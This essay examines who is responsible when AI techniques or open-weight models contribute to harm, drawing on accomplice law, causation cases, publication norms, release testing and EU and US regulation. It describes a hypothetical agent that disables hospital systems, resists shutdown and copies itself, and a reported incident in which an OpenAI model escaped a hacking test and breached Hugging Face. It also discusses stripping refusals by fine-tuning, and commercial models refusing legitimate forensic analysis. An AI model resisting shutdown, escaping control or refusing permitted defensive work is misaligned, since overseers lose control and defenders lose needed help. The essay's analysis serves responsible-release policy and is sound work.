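The trader in Kaiserman's example knows which customer is planning a murder. A laboratory that puts weights online supplies everyone on the same terms, and may be almost certain that some users will do harm without knowing who they are or what they will do. This general knowledge falls somewhere between knowing about a particular crime and ignoring a risk. On Kaiserman's account, the laboratory contributes to a harm if an attacker uses its model, but its responsibility also depends on whether releasing the model was culpable.

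Accomplice law usually requires more than general knowledge of possible misuse. Capps (2020), in *Accomplice Liability*, shows how much American states differ. Missouri requires that the helper acted with the purpose of promoting the crime, while Washington requires only knowledge that the act would promote or facilitate it. A laboratory that hopes nobody will misuse its model would not be an accomplice in Missouri, and probably not in Washington either if it knew of no particular crime.

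The US Supreme Court has considered suppliers of this kind twice in recent years. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They argued that the companies had aided the attack by letting the group use their platforms and not doing enough to remove it. The Court ruled unanimously for the companies because they had provided a service to the general public, had given the group no special treatment and had little connection with the attack.

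In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico sued American gun makers over violence by drug cartels, arguing that the companies had helped some dealers sell guns illegally to traffickers. The Court again ruled unanimously for the companies, because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that they aided and abetted those sales. Supplying dealers in general while knowing that some break the law was not enough.

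The result was different in *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which a drug company sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could have needed and encouraged large orders. The Court upheld the company's conviction for conspiracy. A laboratory that gave special help to a customer it knew was breaking into hospitals would resemble this company, while one that only published its weights would be more like Twitter or the gun makers.

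The comparison with Twitter is imperfect, though. Much of the complaint against Twitter was that it failed to remove people from an existing service, whereas releasing weights is a deliberate act. A laboratory also can't take back a download the way Twitter could close an account. Both recent decisions concern aiding and abetting under particular statutes, and neither implies that a general supplier contributes nothing to the harm or can never be negligent.

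### A malicious user and a careless deployer

The malicious user who attacked the hospital is fully to blame. T's author contributed to the attack but was not an accomplice, because they neither knew about it nor wanted it. If the author is to blame at all, it is for taking an unreasonable risk. The third party who removed the model's refusals is harder to excuse, because the change made misuse easier and they may have known what some users wanted it for.

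Suppose instead that nobody attacks the hospital. A company adapts Laboratory A's model to recommend drug doses, skips most of the testing and sells it to the hospital, where it recommends a fatal dose. The company acted freely, but it did not intend to exploit a dangerous situation or know that the doses were wrong, so Hart and Honoré's principle doesn't apply. According to Simester, criminal courts usually ask in such cases whether the intervening act was extraordinary.

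Two stabbing cases show how this works. In *Smith*, comrades carrying a stabbed soldier to a medical station dropped him twice, and he was given the wrong treatment there. He died while still bleeding from the wound, and the attacker was guilty of murder despite the others' mistakes. In *Jordan*, the wound had largely healed when the hospital gave the victim a drug it knew he could not tolerate. The court called the treatment "palpably wrong", and the stabbing did not count as the legal cause of death.

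By analogy, if a defect in Laboratory A's model produced the fatal recommendation, ordinary carelessness by the company would not displace the laboratory's contribution. The law might treat that contribution as displaced if the company had ignored a clear warning never to use the model for medicine. Either way, T's author is less exposed than the laboratory unless the defect came from T.

Simester adds that a failure to act can't break a causal chain. If a doctor forgets to give a poisoned patient the antidote, the patient still dies of the poison, and the doctor and the poisoner both contribute. Similarly, if a company fails to test a defective model, the defect is still part of what caused the harm. Laboratories therefore can't use their customers' carelessness as a complete defence.

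### When nobody intended the harm

In a third chain, the hospital gives an AI agent built with T the ordinary task of freeing up space on its computers. The agent shuts down systems that doctors need, gets around attempts to stop it and copies itself to other machines. Patients die, although nobody wanted any of this.

Hart and Honoré's principle protects earlier contributors when a later person deliberately took advantage of the situation, but in this chain there may be no such person. The hospital may have given the agent too much access, and the laboratory may have tested it badly, but those would be careless acts, not deliberate exploitation. If everyone took reasonable care, nobody may be to blame, though T could still be one of the causes of the deaths.

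A natural event may be a better comparison for the agent's behaviour than a criminal's choice. Simester discusses a New Zealand case in which a man assaulted a woman and left her unconscious on a beach below the high-water mark, where the tide drowned her. The court held that he had caused her death. It would probably have decided otherwise if he had left her above the mark and a freak wave had reached her. If we treat the agent's behaviour like the tide, we have to ask whether it was extraordinary. The answer can change over time, because behaviour that would have astonished developers when the author published T may be familiar by the time the hospital uses the agent. The cases also differ in that the man had committed an assault, whereas publishing T may have been entirely reasonable.

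Someone might object that an AI agent, unlike a tide, makes its own choices. Capps illustrates the traditional legal distinction with a stolen wallet. If Peter programs a drone to take it, Peter commits the theft. If Alice pays Peter to take it, the usual view is that Peter commits the theft and Alice is his accomplice, because Peter acts voluntarily and a drone doesn't. An agent that makes its own plans is less like a tool than the drone is, but planning alone doesn't mean it acts voluntarily as Peter does.

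The best reason to count an AI system's action as a choice is that the system can compare options, change its plans and do things its developers never expected. But unpredictability alone doesn't make an action free, since a turbulent stream is also unpredictable. Simester connects autonomy with the ability to reflect on and moderate one's own reasoning, which he thinks Pavlov's dog lacked. An AI system that reviews and corrects its own plans has something like this ability, though whether that amounts to autonomy is open to dispute.

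Even if an AI system can choose freely, the reasons for protecting earlier contributors apply poorly to its developers. Simester's principle prevents one person's choices from making another person a criminal, and it works partly because the person who made the choice can answer for it. A court can't punish an AI system or make it compensate the victims. Developers also shape what a system tends to do, whereas the person who planted the bomb had no part in forming the arsonist's character. And if a system's independence excused its developers, they would have a better defence the less control they kept.

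Blomberg discusses an even more extreme case of shaping an agent, adapted from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Diana, a supremely intelligent being, creates a zygote that will grow into a self-controlled adult. She does so because she has worked out that thirty years later this adult will decide, after rational deliberation, to kill Mouzone. Blomberg thinks Diana is responsible for the killing. If he is right, developers who built a free agent in order to do harm could not use its freedom as an excuse.

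Unlike Diana, developers who lose control of a system neither intend the harm nor know that it will happen. Their responsibility depends on the risks they took in training and releasing the system, whether or not its actions count as choices. T's author is further removed from the harm and did not decide what the system would learn to do, what access it would have or who would supervise it. The author can reasonably place responsibility on the people who made those decisions, but has much less reason to place it on the system.

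## What authors and releasers can foresee and what they owe

Publishing a paper is the author's own decision, whatever other people later do with it. But the author isn't to blame for a later harm just because the paper helped cause it. The author must also have been able to foresee harm of that general kind, and must have had a reasonable alternative, such as publishing later or leaving out the code. The benefits the author could expect must also have been too small to justify the added risk.

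The philosopher Heather Douglas argues in Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?* that scientists are responsible for unintended uses of their work that are readily foreseeable. In her terms, a scientist who never thinks about plausible harms is negligent, and one who recognises them and does nothing is reckless. But a negligent scientist isn't always to blame for the result. Suppose T's author never considered misuse, but careful thought would have confirmed that publishing was right. The author was careless, but it would be odd to blame them for the attack, since a careful author would have published the same paper.

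An author also can't justify publishing everything just by showing that the good outweighs the harm, because publishing less might do more net good. Suppose that, after allowing for substitutes, publishing T with ready-made code has expected benefits of 100 and adds expected harms of 30, while publishing the paper without the code has benefits of 90 and adds harms of 10. The net benefit is 70 with the code and 80 without it, so the author should leave the code out. Nobody has figures this exact, and the people who benefit are usually not the people who get hurt, which is a reason to require more than a narrow surplus of benefit over harm.

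### A technique, a set of weights and a tool

| | Technique T | Laboratory A's weights | A break-in testing tool such as Artex |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the releaser can foresee | Cheaper training will also help some people who mean harm | Somebody will remove the refusals and share the result | Some users will attack systems without permission |
| Main alternatives | Publish later, or without code | Host the model, or release it in stages | Check who the users are |
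| Main benefits | Cheaper research and products of many kinds | Private use, adaptation and independent study | Finding weaknesses before attackers do |

Foreseeability is hardest to establish for T. There is little doubt about it for weights, because people have already fine-tuned thousands of open models to disable their safeguards. Laboratory A can't rely on most users lacking the skill to do this. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, points out that one capable team can strip a model's safeguards and upload the result for everyone else. The dispute over weights is therefore mostly about whether a hosted service would have provided enough of the benefits.

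Proper use and misuse of a tool like Artex involve the same actions and differ in whether the system's owner agreed to them. Misuse is easy to foresee. Checking users is a reasonable alternative to giving the tool to anyone, since professional testers can usually show who they are and whom they work for. A developer who gives such a tool to anonymous strangers needs to explain why checking them would have lost too much of the benefit, not just say that the tool was for authorised testing.

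### Whether foundational research has no particular use

Researchers who develop general techniques often say that their work is foundational and has no particular use, harmful or otherwise. Conferences partly accept this. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, introduced a checklist for authors in 2021, and its guidelines say that authors should point out negative applications of foundational work if there is a "direct path" to them. ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for the main language-technology conferences, similarly expects many papers to be foundational, but encourages authors to discuss risks if they "see a path" to an application.

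T's author would probably have nothing to report under the "direct path" standard, because T makes training cheaper in general and several other people have to act before anyone attacks a hospital. Douglas's view is more demanding, because a misuse that takes many steps can still be readily foreseeable, as it is when a model has very many users. The wording "see a path" is also weak because an author who never looks for a path will not see one, and Douglas calls failing to look negligence.

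The checklist, however, covers what to write in a paper, while Douglas discusses what scientists are to blame for. A conference can reasonably spare authors from adding the same paragraph about misuse to every paper on faster training, because readers would learn nothing from it, but that doesn't excuse authors from thinking about misuse. In its code of ethics, which is broader than the checklist, NeurIPS asks contributors to consider foreseeable situations in which people could use their technology to injure or kill, including through misuse.

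"No particular use" could mean that the author had no use in mind. That is a good answer to an accusation of malice, but Douglas argues that people are responsible for more than what they intend. It could also mean that a general technique has too many uses for anyone to foresee the harmful ones, which is usually false. An author can foresee that a method that makes all training cheaper will also make it cheaper for criminals, without predicting which criminals will use it.

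A better version of the defence accepts that some misuse is foreseeable but denies that this helps anyone decide what to do. Somebody may misuse almost any technique, so the possibility of misuse can't be a reason to withhold T in particular. Douglas's main examples don't answer this argument, because they are experiments that make viruses more transmissible or more deadly, where the danger is specific and easy to see. She thinks that if somebody used such research to start an outbreak, the people who released the virus would be the most blameworthy, but the scientists might be to blame as well.

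The defence fails when an author knows something that sets their work apart. T's author knows how much money T saves, because that is its main result. If T cuts the cost of a training run from $1 million to $900,000, it probably brings in few new developers. If it cuts the cost to $50,000, many groups that could not afford to train a model now can, and some may be dangerous. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) similarly links a greater contribution to a greater responsibility to consider the paper's impact. Partnership on AI is a non-profit organisation whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups.

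What an author could know also depends on when the work came out. The LoRA paper of 2021 was about language models, and Stable Diffusion did not yet exist. Its authors could have foreseen that cheaper fine-tuning would help people adapt models for bad purposes as well as good ones, but hardly that strangers would use the method to make tens of thousands of deepfake generators. Two years later, a programmer writing a beginner's tool for making LoRAs from photographs could have seen people doing this on Civitai. The programmer may have contributed much less to the technique but had far more reason to expect the harm.

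Authors can look for such evidence. A computer vision researcher in 2020 could have searched the patents that cited earlier papers in the subfield and found out whether surveillance companies were using that research. Many researchers told Partnership on AI that they felt ill-equipped to predict consequences, and they may well be right. But they can ask people who know more, as Douglas recommends, so what an author "could know" includes what they would have learned by making a reasonable effort to ask.

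### Disclosure, delay and withholding for papers

AI researchers began to experiment with publication rules in 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, starting with smaller versions. NeurIPS required authors to write a statement on "broader impact" in 2020, and replaced it with a checklist the next year. Partnership on AI drew on this experience to make six recommendations. It said authors should report more about their work and talk openly about its consequences. Research leaders should review those consequences earlier and praise researchers who find problems. Conferences should make engagement with consequences part of peer review, and set up a separate process for assessing papers by risk.

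The recommended disclosures cover what a paper contributes, why the authors wrote it, what might follow from it and how much computing the work used. For a technique that manipulates video, for instance, the authors could mention its legitimate use in film effects, the danger of deepfakes made without consent, and algorithms that detect altered images. Writing such a warning takes little effort, but it prevents harm only if a reader acts on it. It can also give attackers ideas. This risk seems small for T, because everybody knows that people can misuse cheap models, and greater for a paper that describes an unfamiliar attack.

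Postponing publication has a more direct effect. An earlier web page by Partnership on AI lists several ways to do it: waiting until defences are ready, announcing a fixed date so that others can prepare, or holding the work back until another group is about to publish something similar. If T's author waits for a rival, T adds little danger, because a substitute is nearly certain by then. But the author may lose the credit for the discovery, and a competitor may use the delay to launch a similar system with no safeguards.

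Delaying publication is most useful when somebody can fix the problem in the meantime. In computer security, researchers who find a bug usually tell the software's maker before they tell the public, so that the maker can write a patch. Partnership on AI notes that AI researchers often have nobody equivalent to tell. A technique for making convincing fake video, for example, exploits a weakness in human eyesight, which no company can patch. The author could warn people who build detectors, but would have to find out which of them are genuine, and asking around may reveal the technique.

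An author can also publish an insight without the trained model or code that puts it to use. This works well when attackers mainly lack skill, but less well when the insight is the hard part. Partnership on AI imagines a student who reconstructs a whole system from the parts its developers considered safe to publish.

Withholding T altogether gives the most protection if nobody else is close to discovering it, but loses the most benefit if T would have done a lot of good. By the time a paper is ready, researchers may also no longer be able to choose freely, because a grant requires them to publish everything or a student's degree depends on the paper. Earlier review avoids some of this pressure, because a project that has barely begun is easier to change.

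### Testing weights before release

A laboratory that releases weights can test the finished model, whereas a researcher who publishes a general technique can't test every system that others will build with it. Ordinary tests examine the model as the laboratory trained it, but attackers can change the weights once they are public. Concordia AI and Z.ai therefore recommend that, before release, developers fine-tune their own models to be as dangerous as they can make them, measure what the models can do, and compare the results with those of other open and closed models. OpenAI's researchers did this for biology and hacking before the company released gpt-oss-120b.

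Such tests give a better idea of the worst case, but no guarantee. Zhang quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Part of the problem is that attackers can make far more attempts than testers do. If testers make 300 independent attempts to get a working attack from a model and all of them fail, they can be fairly confident that the true success rate is below 1 per cent, because at that rate there would be only a 5 per cent chance of 300 failures. But if the rate is 0.5 per cent, attackers who make 100,000 attempts will succeed about 500 times. Attackers may also be more skilled than the testers, or have better tools a year later.

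To address part of this problem, Zhang proposes that developers write down, before testing, which attackers they have in mind, much as medical researchers publish their analysis plans before a trial. A developer who tests only against amateurs then can't present the results as if they covered a well-funded criminal group.

Concordia AI and Z.ai sort models into three zones according to the results. Developers can release a model openly if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for maliciously altered variants. If the risk is tolerable only with extra protection, they should restrict access or release the model in stages. If it crosses a "red line", such as a serious danger from biological weapons, they should suspend the release. The thresholds should be stricter for open models than for closed ones, since a company that hosts a model can still cut off abusive users.

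Releasers making this assessment can't rely much on safeguards that train a model to refuse. According to the framework, a few steps of fine-tuning can often remove these safeguards, and researchers have defeated leading "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Removing dangerous material from the training data works better because attackers can't reactivate knowledge the model never learned, though they can still supply the missing information in a prompt or let the model search for documents.

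Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners evaluated it first, then more people got access through a hosted service, and the company published the full weights after finishing its evaluations and preparations. This gave defenders some time. But the restrictions ended when the weights came out, so the last stage was justified only if the risk from altered variants was acceptable by then. Z.ai helped write the framework that presents this release as a good example, and Anthropic, which found the model's safeguards easy to bypass, is a competitor. An independent evaluator with full access to the weights would be a better judge than either company.

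The framework's section on identifying risks leaves out loss of control, where an AI system does harm that nobody asked for, because its writers know of no substantial evidence that open release makes this danger worse. It is still among the red lines that should stop a release, so developers have to check for it before they publish a model's weights.

### Duties that remain after release

Laboratory A can't recall its model, but it can still reduce the harm. It can publish a corrected version, warn users about flaws, monitor the variants that people share publicly and report dangerous ones to hosting sites. It can also release a program that detects the model's output, and tell defenders which attacks the model is good at. Concordia AI and Z.ai suggest also monitoring similar hosted models for misuse, because people who download weights may be attempting the same things unobserved.

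None of these measures works as well as a product recall, because old copies of the model keep working. Some developers put hidden marks in a model's weights so that investigators can recognise its variants, but a determined person can remove them. If a developer learns after release that a model belongs in the red zone, the main remaining option is to strengthen whatever the model threatens, for instance by helping hospitals replace vulnerable computers.

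These duties do not depend on wrongdoing. Like the person who unavoidably trips a stranger, a laboratory that released its weights for good reasons may owe help when a variant turns out to be dangerous. It knows the model better than almost anyone, so its help is valuable. T's author knows much less about Laboratory A's model. It would be reasonable to expect the author to answer defenders' questions about T and add a warning to the paper's web page, but not to spend the rest of their career tracking every system that uses T.

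A laboratory should also consider what it learned after one release when it plans the next. If people removed the safeguards from its last model within a day, it can't plausibly say that it didn't foresee this happening again.

### The Hugging Face breach

Open-weight models can help defenders. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) explains that the company needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no passwords or attack data had to leave the company.

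GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face understand the breach and find out which credentials it affected, but it did not stop the attack, although some accounts gave it a larger role. According to EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026), staff had already cut off the intruder's access to the internal network when they began using the model to decode the intruder's actions. OpenAI later said that the intruder was one of its own models, which had escaped from an internal test of hacking ability. That test used different safeguards from those on OpenAI's public products.

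Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026) that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". His company's business depends on open models, but the incident supports his claim. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, concluded that American companies should stop limiting their models on tasks that Chinese models perform without difficulty.

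Sacks's conclusion is about the safeguards on closed models, and following it would not require anyone to release weights. A commercial provider could approve security teams in advance and let them submit attack data. That would have prevented the blocked requests, though Hugging Face would still have had to send sensitive information to another company. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers before they need one.

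Anyone who discounts the harms of a release because other models could have caused them should also discount its benefits when other models could have provided them. If another open model could have analysed the logs equally well, GLM-5.2 still contributed to the investigation, but its release made less difference than it might seem.

Open weights also have many benefits outside emergencies. Researchers need the weights to study how a model works internally. A clinic can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company, and speakers of a neglected language can adapt one when its developer has no commercial reason to do so. Hosted access provides only some of these benefits. The benefits are a strong reason to release models that add little danger, as most open-weight models probably do.

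### Chilled science and concentrated power

A common objection to restraint is that it damages science. Partnership on AI agrees that openness lets researchers find errors, reproduce results and build on each other's work. It also lists ways review could go wrong. People might avoid review if the procedures are slow, and small organisations might struggle to pay for it. A talented young researcher might choose an employer that lets its staff publish everything. A company could keep a result secret for profit and say it was acting responsibly.

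These are good objections to reviewing every paper in the same way. A short first check could let most papers through immediately, leaving time for the few that make a dangerous task much easier. Universities and conferences could give researchers credit for work they delay, so that caution does not end their careers. Reviewers would still sometimes hold up harmless papers, but the risk of needless delay is easier to accept for a technique that gives thousands of people a dangerous ability than for one that saves a few per cent on a training run.

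The other main objection is that restraint leaves powerful models in the hands of a few companies and the governments that regulate them. Users of hosted models depend on both for access, whereas nobody can remotely disable a model that people have already downloaded. For example, on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide.

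Open weights spread power less evenly than this comparison suggests. The largest models need expensive hardware, so well-funded organisations get the most from them, whether their aims are good or bad. The company that trained a model also decides whether to release the next one. In a report with another committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (November 2026) describes open release as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. The committee has its own political aims, but a business can come to rely on free models and then find that newer versions cost money.

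Concern about concentrated power is a good reason to prefer the least restrictive precaution that works. Giving access to independent researchers, or to defenders in many countries, can spread some of the benefits without making a dangerous model available to everyone. Concern about concentrated power is a weaker reason to release a model whose altered variants could do catastrophic harm, because the people harmed would have had no say in the release either.

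### Product liability in the European Union

European law offers one way to distinguish the people who make early work from those who sell products based on it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It makes manufacturers pay for death, injury and some other losses that defective products cause to individuals, even if the manufacturers were not careless. The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, but not information such as the content of an e-book or mere source code. T's author is therefore very unlikely to face a claim under the directive for publishing a paper.

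The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product and sells it, the company, not the original developer, is liable for defects in the software. A patient injured by the hospital's drug recommendations could therefore claim against the company that sold the system, even if the defect came from weights that a volunteer had put online for free.

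It is less clear whether Laboratory A could rely on this exclusion. The directive's preamble describes free and open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and which people can freely use, modify and pass on. Many open-weight models come without their training code or with licences that forbid some uses. A laboratory may also give away weights to attract customers to its paid services, and courts may have to decide whether that is a commercial activity.

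The attack on the hospital would be harder to bring under the directive than the wrong dose. Laboratory A could argue that its model was not defective when released and that the third party created the danger by removing the refusals. But if the model was defective, the attacker's part in the harm would not reduce the laboratory's liability. The directive thus gives less weight to an intervening agent than criminal law often does.

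An injured person has three years to sue after they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for the modified product. A manufacturer can usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This is similar to asking what an author could know at publication, but the defence depends on what science as a whole could reveal, not on what the manufacturer noticed.

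The EU's AI Act imposes duties before anyone is harmed. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, developers of openly licensed general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have to evaluate them, test them against attacks and report serious incidents. Anyone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties if the change significantly affects its capabilities, generality or systemic risk. This could cover a third party who makes a model much more dangerous, though an anonymous uploader may be hard to find.

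### The American debate over open weights

The United States had no general ban on releasing or using open weights in early December 2026. In August, the White House showed leading companies a plan for voluntary government testing of advanced models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the plan would exempt open models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) added that it covered closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and that open-weight models might face review later if their abilities jumped. The White House had not published the plan by mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was unclear which models the plan covered.

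The exemption for open-weight models makes sense if they are well behind closed ones, since the government can then spend its time on the most capable systems. But it means officials get an early look only at closed models, which companies can withdraw after release. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, so a review that starts after a jump in ability becomes public is too late to affect the release. The government would need to hear about the jump while the developer was still testing.

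Congress has concentrated on where models come from. In September it advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). In October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reported that officials had not used claims that Chinese developers copied American models as grounds for putting them on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named organisations. The House committees' November report warned businesses against building Chinese models into their systems and named Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere as users (Smalley, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). Its recommendations included building an American alternative and tracking which models organisations run.

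These proposals mostly concern dependence on China and hidden flaws in Chinese models. They barely cover what an American laboratory owes to the victims of someone who misuses its weights, although an attack on a hospital is just as dangerous to patients when the attacker uses an American model.

Businesses would oppose stricter rules, and courts might too. On 2 December, Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance had asked lawmakers to protect access, citing lower costs across many industries. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but argues that any licensing system should protect speech either way. A research paper is much more clearly speech than model weights are, so an American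 law requiring a licence to publish T would be harder to defend than one requiring a licence to release Laboratory A's model.
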